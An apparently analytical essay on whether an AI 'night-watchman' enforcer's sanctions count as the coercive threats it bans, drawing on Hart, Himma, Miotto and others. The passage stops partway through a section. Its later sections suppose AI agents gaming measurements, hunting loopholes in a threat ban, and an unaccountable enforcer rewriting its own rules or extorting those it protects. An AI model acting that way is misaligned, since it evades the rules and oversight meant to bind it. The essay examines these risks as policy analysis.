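# Whether an AI enforcer's own sanctions are the coercive threats it forbids

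## The puzzle and the example used to test it

A threat ban is a rule against getting one's way by threatening others. It comes up in writing about the world after advanced AI, where some authors imagine an enforcer, a body run wholly or partly by AI. It would be strong enough to hold every other agent, including states, companies and other AI systems, to a short list of prohibitions. The usual way to uphold a prohibition is to announce a penalty for breaking it, and an announced penalty looks much like a threat. So an enforcer that bans threats seems to do what it bans. Whether it does depends on what counts as a threat, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s.

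No such enforcer exists, and nobody has shown how to build one, but there are proposals. Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, sketches an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, whose only job is to keep the peace. He takes the name from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, guards its own monopoly on force, and does nothing else. Neyman's ASI would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary murders to the police. He also wants it to prevent extortion between countries. His example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

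An enforcer might also emerge without anyone planning it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that whichever company, country or group of countries controls superintelligence could "organically evolve into something akin to a world government". Its leaders would then have to decide what to forbid, including whether to forbid threats.

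### Why anyone would ban threats

The main argument comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They begin with the hopeful idea that groups with very different moral views could trade and each get nearly everything they wanted. For example, one group could shape our galaxy to its taste while another gets the rest. Superintelligence could help by making contracts that nobody can break.

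Unfortunately, the power to bind oneself is just as useful for making threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit herself to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources. The animals suffer if he refuses, and his resources go to things he thinks worthless if he complies. Either way, unlike someone dealing with a trading partner, he will probably judge the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

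A note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats in the most harmful way possible. If bad things count exactly as much as good things, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources no longer do any good and one because they now do harm. If bad things count 100 times as much, the 1% contributes −100 against +99 from everything else, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing. Even threats that nobody carries out can do harm. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

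The 1% figure illustrates the stakes, and the essay doesn't estimate how many threats would be carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject in depth and that little public writing on it exists, partly because the people who study threats worry about encouraging them. Still, the arithmetic shows that anyone who weighs bad outcomes heavily can't dismiss executed threats just because they would be rare.

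Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable". Existing law already covers many threats. Threatening a violent crime is often itself a crime, and a contract signed under duress may be unenforceable. But the threshold is high. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her. They point out that no legal system has yet drawn a line that excludes the threats they fear, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

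*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats work, gives a plausible reason why the powerful might not agree to a ban. Extortion destroys value overall, so an agent that doesn't know whether it will threaten or be threatened has reason to want less of it, but an agent confident that it will only ever do the threatening does not. Even those who would benefit from a ban may prefer to let somebody else bear the burden of enforcing it.

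### The words

Everyday speech uses most of the key terms loosely, so it helps to fix them.

A *threat* (short for conditional threat) is an announcement that harm will follow unless the hearer complies. The speaker makes it to secure compliance, and making it is presumed to be wrong. A landlord who tells a tenant to drop a complaint or lose the heating is making a threat. A *warning* (short for conditional warning) has the same form, but the speaker has reason to do what they announce anyway, and making it is not presumed to be wrong. A woman who tells a driver that she will have his car towed if he leaves it across her drive is giving a warning. She needs to get to work, so she would call the tow truck even if she couldn't speak to him first. A threat and a warning can have identical wording, so any test for telling them apart has to look at the speaker's reasons.

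A *sanction* is a burden that someone imposes on an agent for breaking a rule, such as a library's fine for a late book. *Coercion* is the widest term. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A mugger who threatens someone with a knife coerces, and so does a bouncer who drags a drunk out of a bar without making any threat. *Extortion* is narrower, and means using a threat to obtain something one has no right to. The standard case is the protection racket, where a shopkeeper pays criminals every week so that they don't break his windows.

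That leaves two ways of preventing harm. *Deterrence* influences people's choices. For example, drivers slow down near a speed camera because they don't want the fine. A sanction imposed for that effect is a deterrent sanction. *Containment* removes the ability to do harm, so it works whatever the person wants to do. For example, a host can contain a drunk guest by taking away his car keys.

### The argument and the four answers

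With those terms in place, the charge against the enforcer takes three lines.

1. The threat ban forbids every agent to threaten, that is, to announce harm in order to change what the hearer does.
2. The enforcer announces harm to anyone who breaks the ban, in order to change what its hearers do.
3. So the enforcer breaks the threat ban.

The puzzle is much older than AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, state enforcement of law is among the clearest uses of coercion, and it is usually justified as a way to prevent private violence and coercion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous a related comparison between the law and a gunman. The difficulty comes partly from how philosophers now understand coercion. Anderson (2010) observes in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that the great majority of accounts follow a 1969 paper by Nozick and treat coercion as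 pressure that one agent puts on another's will through threats. On that view, a published list of penalties is an obvious candidate for coercion.

States mostly don't have to resolve this, because everyone understands that the law against menaces isn't meant to cover judges. The designers of an AI enforcer could rely less on that understanding. They would have to write the rule down for a machine that might apply it literally, and persuade powerful states to accept it when those states could fairly ask why only their own threats are banned.

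Neyman's proposal is a very gentle form of enforcement, but it doesn't entirely avoid harm or pressure. If his night watchman saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia continued, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This is a warning followed by containment, with no punishment. But destroying an army's weapons harms the state that owns them, and the warning is meant to get Russia to back off.

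There are four possible answers to the charge.

**Sanctions are warnings, not threats.** On this view, line 1 defines threats too broadly. The woman with the blocked drive also announces something unwelcome in the hope of changing the driver's behaviour, but she isn't threatening him. She has a reason to tow the car anyway, because towing it clears her drive. The enforcer would be in her position if it had a similar reason to impose its sanctions. But a fine meant only to deter agents has no comparable use once an agent has ignored the announcement.

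**The ban covers only wrongful threats.** Line 1 has to be narrowed in any case, because as written it would also forbid an employer to warn an employee that they will be fired if they are late again. Ordinary life depends on such warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* notes that once a general system of law enforcement is in place, companies and informal groups can set up their own sanctions and rewards and expect them to have certain effects. This answer still has to explain which threats are wrongful. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman has proposed that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, finds that inadequate. He compares a credible bluff with a deliberately false warning about some other danger, and argues that the bluff is likely to be a worse wrong, and a different kind of wrong.

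*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a more practical account, in which people condemn extortion and accept retaliation mainly because the average agent loses from extortion and can gain from retaliation. This would make most sensible sanctions acceptable, but the verdict would depend on a calculation of who benefits. The essay's own example is an awkward one, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. The law is technically extortion if a pure egoist would by default have walked past, but it counts as legitimate because nearly everyone is better off with it.

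**Sanctions are threats, but authorised ones.** This answer keeps the broad definition but rejects the words "every agent" in line 1, so the ban binds everyone except the enforcer. Similarly, the law lets a bailiff, but not a burglar, take someone's television. This is the simplest answer to write into a rule. But someone has to grant the exemption, and an agent that never accepted the enforcer will ask who did. The doubt about whether a threat-preventing legal system could be agreeable to all is strongest for this answer.

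**The charge is correct.** The enforcer does what it forbids, so its designers could give up the ban, rely on containment instead of announced penalties, or admit that the rule is one the strongest party imposes on the rest. Giving up penalties could make extortion more common. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the possibility of retaliation, including legal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today.

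The answer need not be the same for every sanction. A small fine imposed after a fair hearing might be authorised even if a ruinous one is extortion.

### A, B and the enforcer

A numerical example makes the answers easier to compare. The one used here is adapted from an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Pressing it would cost her $500. The version here uses smaller numbers and adds an enforcer.

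A tells B to hand over 10 units or lose 40. A would inflict the loss with a device, and would lose 5 units by using it. A has no claim to B's units, so the demand is extortion. The enforcer can either fine A 30 units for making the threat or disable the device, and loses 2 units either way. A unit is worth the same to all three parties, and the units A loses in a fine are destroyed. The table measures gains and losses relative to the point before A made the threat, and assigns no value to the device itself.

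| What happens | A | B | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A uses the device | −5 | −40 | 0 |
| B pays and the enforcer fines A | −20 | −10 | −2 |
| B refuses, A uses the device and the enforcer fines A | −35 | −40 | −2 |
| The enforcer disables the device before B pays | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Without an enforcer, a B that believes A and considers only this encounter will pay, since 10 is less than 40. With an enforcer, if A is sure that B will pay and expects to be fined with probability *p*, the threat is worth 10 − 30*p* to A. This is positive only when *p* is below one third, so the fine deters A if A expects the enforcer to catch it more than one time in three.

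If B refuses, A must spend 5 units to destroy 40 of B's, and gets nothing back from B. If A ignores the ban, the enforcer must spend 2 units to destroy 30 of A's, and it also gets nothing back in that encounter. Both would rather not carry out what they announced, but both need whoever hears the announcement to believe they will. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a rule of thumb that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts the one making it. By that measure the enforcer's fine is the better threat, because it destroys 15 units for each unit spent, while A's threat destroys 8.

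The obvious differences between A and the enforcer are in their aims and options. A wants 10 units that belong to B, whereas the enforcer wants A to leave B alone and collects nothing from the fine. The enforcer can also disable the device, which costs the same 2 units as the fine and, if done in time, protects B completely even if A never changes its mind.

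## Comparing the enforcer with a gunman

People have long compared states with armed robbers, for much the same reasons that the enforcer resembles A. The best-known reply is Hart's. He thought the comparison left out most of what distinguishes law from robbery, and we can also ask whether an enforcer has the features he listed.

### Austin's commands and Hart's reply

Hart was arguing against John Austin, an English legal philosopher who in 1832 described law as the command of a sovereign backed by a sanction. As Morrison explains in *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, a modern defence of the theory, Austin thought that having an obligation simply means being liable to suffer something unpleasant for disobeying. He explained rights in the same terms, so a farmer's right to keep people out of his field means that the sovereign has commanded everyone else to stay out.

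The enforcer clearly matches this description. It commands agents not to threaten, it attaches a loss of 30 units to disobedience, and no one has authority over it. But A's demand has nearly the same parts, since it is a command with a loss of 40 units attached. A isn't a sovereign, because agents in general don't habitually obey it, but that only means A operates on a small scale.

Hart made this complaint in a lecture he gave in 1957 and published the following year. In the passage Morrison quotes, Hart compares Austin's sovereign to a gunman who addresses a large number of people "accustomed to the racket". He insists that law is not "the gunman situation writ large". He developed the argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and most English-speaking legal philosophers came to accept it.

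### Five questions to ask of an enforcer

Hart distinguished being *obliged* to do something from having an *obligation* to do it. Someone who hands his wallet to a gunman was obliged to do so but had no obligation to. Whether a person is obliged depends on how likely the threat is to be carried out. B is obliged to pay A if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that A will use the device, since a one in four chance of losing 40 is as bad as losing 10 for certain. If B learns that the device is broken, it is no longer obliged. Obligations don't depend on the odds in this way. The legal philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma (2011), in *Towards a Comprehensive Positivist Theory of Legal Obligation*, cites Hart's example of a hardened swindler, who has an obligation to pay his rent even though he feels no pressure to.

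A designer should ask whether the threat ban still binds an agent that expects to get away with breaking it. If the chance of a fine falls to one in five, threatening B is worth 4 units to A, so fear of the fine no longer gives A enough reason to hold back. If the ban is a genuine obligation, A would still be doing wrong by threatening B. An enforcer fails this test if it lets A pay 30 units in advance for permission to threaten B, because the "fine" is then just a price.

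Laws are also general and lasting, while a gunman's order is usually for one person and lapses when he leaves. The difference is only partial, because a protection racket can have standing rates for every shop in the street, and Hart himself imagined a gunman giving orders to many people. An AI enforcer's rules could be less general and lasting than a human government's. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers AI systems that rewrite rules in real time as circumstances change. Kolt argues that such rules would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. The test is whether A could have looked up the ban before it spoke to B, and whether the same words would have applied to anyone else in A's position. An enforcer that sets a new demand for each agent, based on what that agent will probably put up with, is acting like a gunman.

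A legislature makes law only if it follows accepted rules about how to legislate, and Hart pointed out that these rules aren't anyone's commands. A gunman who demands a wallet and then a watch breaks no such rule. Morrison answers by redefining the sovereign as whatever source of signals a population has become locked into following, as drivers are locked into using one side of the road. This may explain why officials keep following a constitution. But a gunman could hold a large group in the same way if each hostage expected all the others to obey him, so being locked in doesn't by itself limit what the sovereign can demand.

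The comparison depends on what the enforcer may not do and what happens if it does it anyway. Suppose it fines A under a rule that it adopted after A made the threat. The fine is void if the system binds its makers, but in a system that fails to bind them, the enforcer notes the irregularity and the fine stands. Kolt worries that AI agents that help write the rules they are subject to could write lenient ones. He observes that AI involvement in writing such rules has begun in a mild form, since the document that guides Anthropic's Claude models lists several of those models among its authors. An enforcer that could edit the definition of "threat" would have a reason to leave out its own announcements.

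Hart thought the comparison's most serious flaw was that many laws don't order anyone to do anything. The law of wills sets out how people can leave a house to a niece, but someone who never makes a will commits no offence. Gunmen don't offer this kind of service, though Morrison thinks they could. He imagines a gunman telling his henchman, within earshot of the prisoners, to shoot any prisoner who promises to share her water and then breaks the promise. The prisoners now have something like a law of contract, and it rests entirely on force. Morrison is right that a rule can give people new powers and still depend on coercion. People pay lawyers to draft contracts because they want to be able to enforce them. But the prisoners can use the rule about promises for their own purposes, which they can't do with an order to hand over their wallets.

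A night-watchman enforcer does badly on this point because its mandate is a list of prohibitions backed by sanctions. It could do better by also giving agents rules they can use. For example, B might be able to lodge a complaint that the enforcer has to answer, or two companies might register a penalty clause in advance so that neither breaks the ban by mentioning the clause later. Each new power would, however, make the enforcer's narrow mandate slightly broader.

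Hart argued that people who take an *internal point of view* of a rule treat it as a reason for acting and as a standard for criticising themselves and others. People in a queue think that someone who pushes in deserves hostility, and don't merely predict that he will meet with it. A gunman's victims have no such attitude to his orders, and they don't resent a fellow victim who escapes without handing over his wallet. To test an enforcer, one can ask what other agents would conclude if one agent threatened another and went unpunished. If they would only lower their estimate of the chance of a fine, they are treating the ban on threats as the victims treat the gunman's orders.

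As Himma reads Hart, a legal system exists when its officials take the internal point of view towards the rules for identifying law and its citizens generally comply, for whatever reason. Himma adds that private acceptance can't bind an official, who could withdraw it at will. Part of what binds each official is pressure from the others. An enforcer run by a single AI has no colleagues to apply that pressure. Adding copies of the AI might not help much because, as Kolt points out, agents built on the same underlying model tend to share its biases and quirks. The pressure would have to come from people, or from AI systems that someone else had built differently.

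### What Hart's argument leaves standing

An enforcer that passes on all five points still tells A that it will destroy 30 of A's units if A threatens B. Hart shows that law is more than threats, but legal sanctions could still be threats.

Hart seems to have accepted this. In a line Himma quotes, Hart allowed that the law typically pressures people by threatening them with physical punishment or other unpleasant consequences. He also thought that the criminal law, which people must obey whether they wish to or not, came closest of any part of law to Austin's description. A ban on threats is a rule of that sort. The legal philosopher Lucas Miotto denies that law threatens people, but his claim depends on how threats differ from warnings, which needs a separate test.

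Hart gives a reason for having sanctions that A can't give for its demand. Woodbury-Smith (2020), in *The Nature of Law and Potential Coercion*, explains that Hart considered coercion a "natural necessity" for creatures like us. Some people will break rules if nothing stops them, so those who would obey willingly need a guarantee that they won't suffer for it. If B gives up making threats and A doesn't, B could lose 10 units every time they meet. The fine makes it safer for B to comply. This is a good argument that the enforcer's threat is justified, and it may persuade agents to accept the ban. But it doesn't make the threat consistent with a rule that forbids all threats, including justified ones.

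### The case that coercion is central to law

Many of Hart's successors went further than he did and treated coercion as a side issue. Adams, in *Coercive Law*, traces this partly to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a society of angels. The angels don't want to disobey, but they can still disagree about who should pay when, for example, a tree damages a neighbour's property, so they would need courts and a legislature but no penalties.

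Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, accepts that law without coercion is possible but doesn't think our account of law should center on that possibility. He compares coercion in law to flight in birds. Some birds can't fly, but someone who studied birds and ignored flying would miss a great deal. He also collected evidence against the view that people commonly obey the law because they feel bound by it as law. Adams suggests that Schauer wins the argument by changing the subject, since he concedes the point about what law must contain and moves on to what it usually contains. For an enforcer, though, what law usually contains is the more useful subject, because the enforcer's designers will be dealing with agents that can't all be relied on to comply without sanctions.

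Pintore's *Which coercion, which method, which normativity?* describes Himma as philosophically "poles apart" from Schauer. Himma does claim that law must be coercive, in that a system counts as law only if it backs some of its rules for ordinary subjects with the threat of a sanction. He reasons that law exists to keep the peace among self-interested beings who don't have enough to go round, and that it can't do so without such threats. Woodbury-Smith quotes him as writing that legal systems "make threats as a means of inducing certain acts or omissions". Himma would therefore have little reason to dispute the charge's description of what the enforcer does.

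Himma, in *Coercive Enforcement and a Positivist Theory of Legal Obligation*, distinguishes the state from the gunman by separating *authorising* force from *applying* it. A gunman's victim has reason to comply only if refusing is likely to do the victim more harm than good. A legal obligation can't depend on such odds, or it would disappear whenever the police were unlikely to notice. Himma argues that a law is binding partly because the system's rules authorise officials to use force against those who break it. He grants that an obligation probably can't exist unless officials also use that force reliably, but he doesn't count their using it as part of what makes the law binding. The officials must also accept the system's basic rules, and the system must be at least minimally effective in regulating what citizens do. In *The Nature of Authority*, he also requires a plausible claim of right,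 which has to rest on a system that its subjects accept or at least acquiesce in. Hans Kelsen also put authorised force at the centre of law, though who may authorise it is a separate problem.

This distinguishes the enforcer from A, because the enforcer's rules authorise the fine, whereas no rule authorises A to destroy B's property. But the distinction may not give A much reason to obey. Himma holds that the only reasons a legal obligation necessarily provides are reasons of self-interest. Suppose the enforcer is generally reliable, but A has found a way to cut its own chance of paying the fine to one in a hundred. A's self-interested reason to obey is then worth 0.3 units, against a gain of 10. A still has its obligation, but in practice it is like a victim who knows the gunman will probably miss. Acquiescence is also an easy condition to meet, since shopkeepers can acquiesce to a protection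 racket for years.

One way the enforcer might try to avoid coercion is to make its fines small. Himma counts a rule as coercive only if the penalty has a realistic chance of deterring people, and by that standard a £5 parking fine in a rich part of London might not be coercive. Adams disagrees. He says an act is coercive if its purpose is to change someone's conduct by threatening a bad consequence, even if the threat doesn't work. I think most people would side with Adams, as a mugger with an unconvincing knife is still trying to coerce his victim. In any case, a fine too small to deter anyone would leave B unprotected.

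The other idea is to replace fines with compensation, so that A only has to give B back its 10 units. Himma argues that ordinary damages for breach of contract aren't coercive, because the person who pays them ends up no worse off than if they had kept the contract. Adams replies that one should instead compare having the rule with not having it, and that the state will take the money by force from a person who refuses to pay damages. Compensation is also a poor deterrent. If B pays up and the enforcer catches A with probability *p*, A expects to keep 10 − 10*p* units. That is never less than zero, so A has nothing to lose by trying.

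### Law that is ready to coerce

Woodbury-Smith takes a position between Hart's and Himma's. She agrees with Hart that a legal system could exist without sanctions, and objects that Himma moves too quickly from the fact that every known system has them to the claim that every possible one must. But she finds it odd to treat such a universal feature as a mere fact about human weakness. She proposes that law is *coercion-apt*, meaning that people can add coercion to it without turning it into something else.

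Someone who tries to win a debate by saying "agree with me, or else" is no longer debating. She thinks the same is true of morality, which depends on people doing the right thing voluntarily. But if one of Raz's angels began to break the rules, the others could introduce penalties and still have a legal system. She compares this potential for coercion with the energy stored in a drawn bow. An obvious objection is that almost anything is "apt" for almost anything, as a car is apt to be blue. She replies that she means something more like a disposition than a bare possibility, though she doesn't make the difference very precise.

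Woodbury-Smith's view is useful to a designer because it means that a ban on threats can be a real rule before anyone attaches a penalty to it. An enforcer could publish the ban and disable devices like A's when it finds them, without announcing any fines. Some pressure would remain, since everyone would know that the enforcer could introduce fines at any time. Her view doesn't settle whether it should introduce them. She says that even a wicked legal system can have good practical reasons to coerce, but that these are not moral reasons. If the enforcer does announce a fine, the charge that it is making the kind of threat it forbids still applies to that fine.

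### When AI agents care only about the penalty

Kolt applies the disagreement between Austin and Hart to AI agents. He places the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes alongside Austin. Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. Holmes's approach would require penalties that work on AI agents, and Kolt's list includes confiscating their assets, barring them from certain activities, and modifying, disabling or destroying them.

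Kolt sees three difficulties. Companies may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business. Humans may be unable to disable agents more capable than they are. The penalties also may not deter, because an AI agent's motivations could differ greatly from those of a person or a corporation. An enforcer stronger than every other agent might overcome the first two difficulties, but strength doesn't solve the third. The 30-unit fine works on A because A minds losing units. An agent willing to lose everything it owns, or to be deleted, as long as its project succeeded would ignore a fine of any size. Some of the penalties on Kolt's list would still stop such an agent, but by containing it rather than deterring it.

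Kolt therefore turns to Hart's internal point of view as an alternative. An agent with this view would comply even when nobody could punish it, and it might respect the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to maximise profit legally. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that humans would never notice. An agent could look for loopholes in a threat ban too. For example, A could set its device to go off automatically unless 10 units arrive, and then mention this to B as a piece of news. An agent that cared only about penalties would ask whether this technically counts as a threat, while one that accepted the ban would see that the ban is meant to prevent it.

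Kolt says it is an open question whether anyone can build agents of the second kind. They are also hard to tell apart from the first kind, because AI agents often find ways to score well on a measurement without doing what it is supposed to measure. Kolt expects that AI could make it possible to detect and penalise even the most minor offences, and fears that this would leave no room for civil disobedience or for challenging bad laws. Such effective enforcement would also make the two kinds of agent harder to tell apart, because it would hide what agents think of the rules. If A is certain to pay the fine, threatening B leaves it 20 units worse off overall, so it will behave well whether or not it accepts the ban. Its designers might find out whether it accepts the ban only when the monitoring failed.

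Even if AI agents turn out to obey only because of the penalties, the ban could still be law. Woodbury-Smith notes in her doctoral thesis that people who follow the law purely out of fear are still following it, whereas acting morally requires the right motive. Hart's account also allows citizens to comply for any reason. But to deter such agents, the enforcer would have to make every breach unprofitable, which means setting the fine higher than the gain divided by the chance of having to pay it. If A could extort 1,000 units and had a one in three chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed 3,000.

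The charge of self-contradiction would also be harder to answer. An agent that accepts the ban doesn't refrain from threats because of the fine, so it is hard to say that the enforcer coerces it. But the fine affects an agent that doesn't accept the ban in the same way that the device affects B, by making one option too unattractive to choose. Public rules, fair procedures and useful powers might matter a great deal to everyone else, but this agent would respond to them only to the extent that they changed what it stood to lose.

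The internal point of view matters even more in the enforcer itself. Nobody can penalize an enforcer that is stronger than everyone else. If it follows rules only to avoid penalties, it has no reason to follow the rules meant to bind it, however well they are drafted. It could offer to protect B from A's demand for 10 units in exchange for 9, and B would be obliged to pay.

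## Telling a threat from a warning

If the enforcer's announcements are warnings, the charge of self-contradiction fails, because a ban on threats doesn't forbid warnings. The woman with the blocked drive was giving a warning because she would have had the car towed anyway. By the same test, when the enforcer tells A that A will lose 30 units if it threatens B, this is a warning if the enforcer would have destroyed those units anyway. "Anyway" can refer to the speaker's reasons, to the speaker's earlier intentions, or to what would have happened if the speaker had been unable to say anything. The enforcer's announcement looks more like a warning on some of these readings than on others.

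Whether a statement is called a threat or a warning affects who has to justify themselves. Edmundson points out in *Is Law Coercive?* that anyone who can describe the law as coercive puts the burden of persuasion on its defenders, and that some suspicion remains even if the defenders make their case. People who merely give warnings don't start with that burden.

### Greenawalt's test and its two readings

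Kent Greenawalt, an American legal scholar, proposed a test in a 1984 article about criminal coercion and free speech. *Don't Feel Threatened by Law* (Miotto 2022) discusses two of his examples. In one, Tim knows that Vicki has had an abortion and that her parents would be appalled. He says he will tell them unless she sleeps with him. Tim has nothing against abortion and would never otherwise have thought of telling her parents. In the other, Tim is disturbed that Vicki is selling drugs from her apartment. He decides to go to the police if that is the only way to stop her, and tells her so.

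Greenawalt calls Tim's demand for sex a *manipulative threat*, meaning that Tim announces an act he would have no reason to do if he had not made the threat. The demand creates the danger that Vicki's parents will find out. This report calls Tim's remark about the police a warning because it tells Vicki about a danger that already exists.

Miotto notices that Greenawalt's wording allows two readings. On the first, a speaker makes a threat only if he has no reason to do what he announces apart from having announced it. On the second, he makes a threat only if he hadn't already formed the intention to do it before he announced it. The philosopher Benjamin Sachs takes the second view in *Why coercion is wrong when it's wrong* (2013).

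The two readings give different results for an agent that plans ahead. Suppose A decides on Monday that it will use the device if B refuses to pay, and tells B on Tuesday. A's only reason to use the device is still to keep its word, so on the first reading it is making a threat. On Sachs's view, taken at face value, A is only giving a warning, because it formed its intention before it spoke to B. That seems wrong, and it would leave a serious gap in a ban that applied to AI systems, which could easily settle a whole plan before sending their first message. It would also let the enforcer off too lightly, because an enforcer with a published list of fines has always formed its intention before it speaks to A.

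Miotto rejects both readings because of a different case. A kidnapper tells a father that to get his son back, he must demand a stranger's wallet, threaten to break the stranger's arm if he refuses, and break it if he does. The father has a reason to break the arm, and intends to do it if necessary, before he speaks to the stranger, but he is still obviously making a threat.

An announcement can give the speaker a new reason to act without being a threat. A professor who tells her students that she will have to fail anyone who leaves a question blank now has a new reason to fail them, since she would look weak if she backed down, but she isn't threatening them.

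According to Miotto, a speaker makes a threat only if his primary reason for carrying out the harm is that he announced it, or if he wants the hearer to think so. The professor can make it even clearer that she is giving a warning by adding "those are just the rules". A robber who lets slip that he plans to kill his victim in any case undermines his threat. The second alternative covers bluffers and the father, who has to come across as an ordinary robber. A also makes a threat on this test, since using the device would lose it 5 units and gain it only a reputation for doing what it says.

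### Why Miotto thinks the law rarely threatens anyone

Miotto uses this test to argue that typical legal systems, meaning those of western democracies and others like them, rarely threaten their citizens. He considers only what officials do in the system's name and within their role and legal powers. He lists eight kinds of act that might look like threats.

| Official act | Miotto's verdict |
|---|---|
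| Law-makers issue a law that prescribes a penalty | Usually a warning |
| Law-makers make something a crime | Not a threat in itself |
| Law-makers authorise officials to use force | Not a threat |
| Police announce force that they have a duty to use | A warning, if they are committed to the duty |
| Police announce force that they may choose to use | Possibly a threat |
| Judges announce a penalty that they have a duty to impose | A warning, if they are committed to the duty |
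| Judges announce a penalty that they may choose to impose | Possibly a threat |
| Police or judges give an order that it is an offence to disobey | Not a threat unless they mean to imply a penalty; if they do, it depends on whether they would have to impose it |

When law-makers publish a law that sends thieves to prison for three to five years, they are making a threat only if they want people to believe that the main reason for locking up a thief is that the law-makers said they would. Miotto thinks they seldom want that. Constitutions generally require them to justify a penalty before they adopt it and forbid arbitrary or disproportionate ones, so law-makers who want to look as if they are doing their job will point to the reasons they already had for the penalty. Publishing the law only makes it permissible to act on those reasons, just as a driving licence makes it permissible for someone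 to drive to work but isn't their reason for going.

Himma had compared authorising officials to use force with a gunman's threat of violence. Miotto replies by imagining a gunman who tells his henchman that he may beat anyone who disobeys. Later the gunman tells a passer-by that the henchman may beat him if he doesn't hand over his wallet. Only the remark to the passer-by is a threat, and Miotto thinks that law-makers who authorise force are more like the gunman instructing his henchman. This reply is less convincing for an enforcer that publishes all its rules so that other agents will read them. If the gunman had pinned his instructions to every lamp post, passers-by would reasonably think he was addressing them too.

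For a designer, the paper's most useful distinction is between penalties that officials must impose and penalties they may impose. Suppose a police officer has a duty to use force against rioters who won't stop, and shouts "Stop, or I'll use force!" She would have the same reason to use force if she had lost her voice, so the shout only gives the rioters information. But being allowed to shoot doesn't in itself give an officer a reason to shoot. If an officer who is merely allowed to shoot says "Stop, or I'll shoot", saying it may be what commits him to shooting.

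Miotto considers these discretionary announcements the best candidates for threats, but he doesn't say how many of them are. Guidelines usually limit an official's discretion, and an official who follows them may act because the guidelines support it, not because he said he would. How many announcements are threats depends on what officials intend, which nobody has properly studied. Miotto adds that most people rarely get a direct order from a police officer or a judge, so the law might seldom threaten most citizens even if every such announcement were a threat.

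An official's duty to impose a sanction helps make announcing it a warning rather than a threat only if the official is committed to that duty. A corrupt policeman who normally ignores speeding might tell a driver that he will write a ticket unless she pays him. He has a duty to write the ticket, but he is still threatening her. Miotto says that officials like this aren't acting in the name of the system. That may be right, but it makes his conclusion easier to reach, because some of the worst official threats no longer count as threats by the law.

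It also doesn't follow that the law isn't coercive. Miotto leaves open whether people can coerce without making threats, and the earlier *What Makes Law Coercive When It Is Coercive* (Miotto 2021) offers an account of what typically makes coercive legal systems coercive.

### An enforcer with no discretion

Designers could remove an AI enforcer's discretion much more thoroughly than anyone can remove a policeman's. Suppose its rules require a 30-unit fine for any agent that threatens another and don't let it waive, reduce or replace the fine. It will then fine A for threatening B whether or not it spoke to A first, so on Miotto's test its notice to A is a warning, like the professor's.

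This would also protect against bribery. A would rather pay the enforcer 15 units than lose 30, and an enforcer that accepted would also save the 2 units it spends to impose the fine. An enforcer free to make that deal could threaten the fine to extract payment, as the corrupt policeman does with his ticket.

The enforcer in the numerical example has more discretion, because it can choose between fining A and disabling the device. If it tells A "withdraw your demand, or I'll fine you as well as disabling the device", the announcement may be the main reason it later imposes the fine. A rule could remove this problem, for example by requiring the enforcer to disable any device it can reach in time and to impose a fine only when it can't. The enforcer would still have to judge whether A's message to B was a threat, but its reasons for choosing a penalty would be the same even if it had said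 nothing to A.

An enforcer without discretion would have to fine an agent for an honest mistake unless its designers had anticipated the mistake. It would also have to be bound by its rules, because if it could edit them, it would have discretion regardless of what they required.

A can give up its discretion too, by setting its device to go off automatically unless B pays and locking itself out of the controls. The device will then go off if B doesn't pay, whether or not A tells B about it, and A can truthfully say that it can't stop it. If a lack of discretion were enough to turn a threat into a warning, A could extort as much as it liked by automating its demands. One could reply that A gave up its discretion only to frighten B, but we can also ask why someone took away the enforcer's discretion.

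### Elhauge's test of contrived threats

*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), by the Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge, calls a threat *contrived* if the speaker would not have taken the threatened action had no threat been possible. If the speaker would have taken it anyway, the statement is an "uncontrived warning". The speaker's wording and purpose do not affect the classification.

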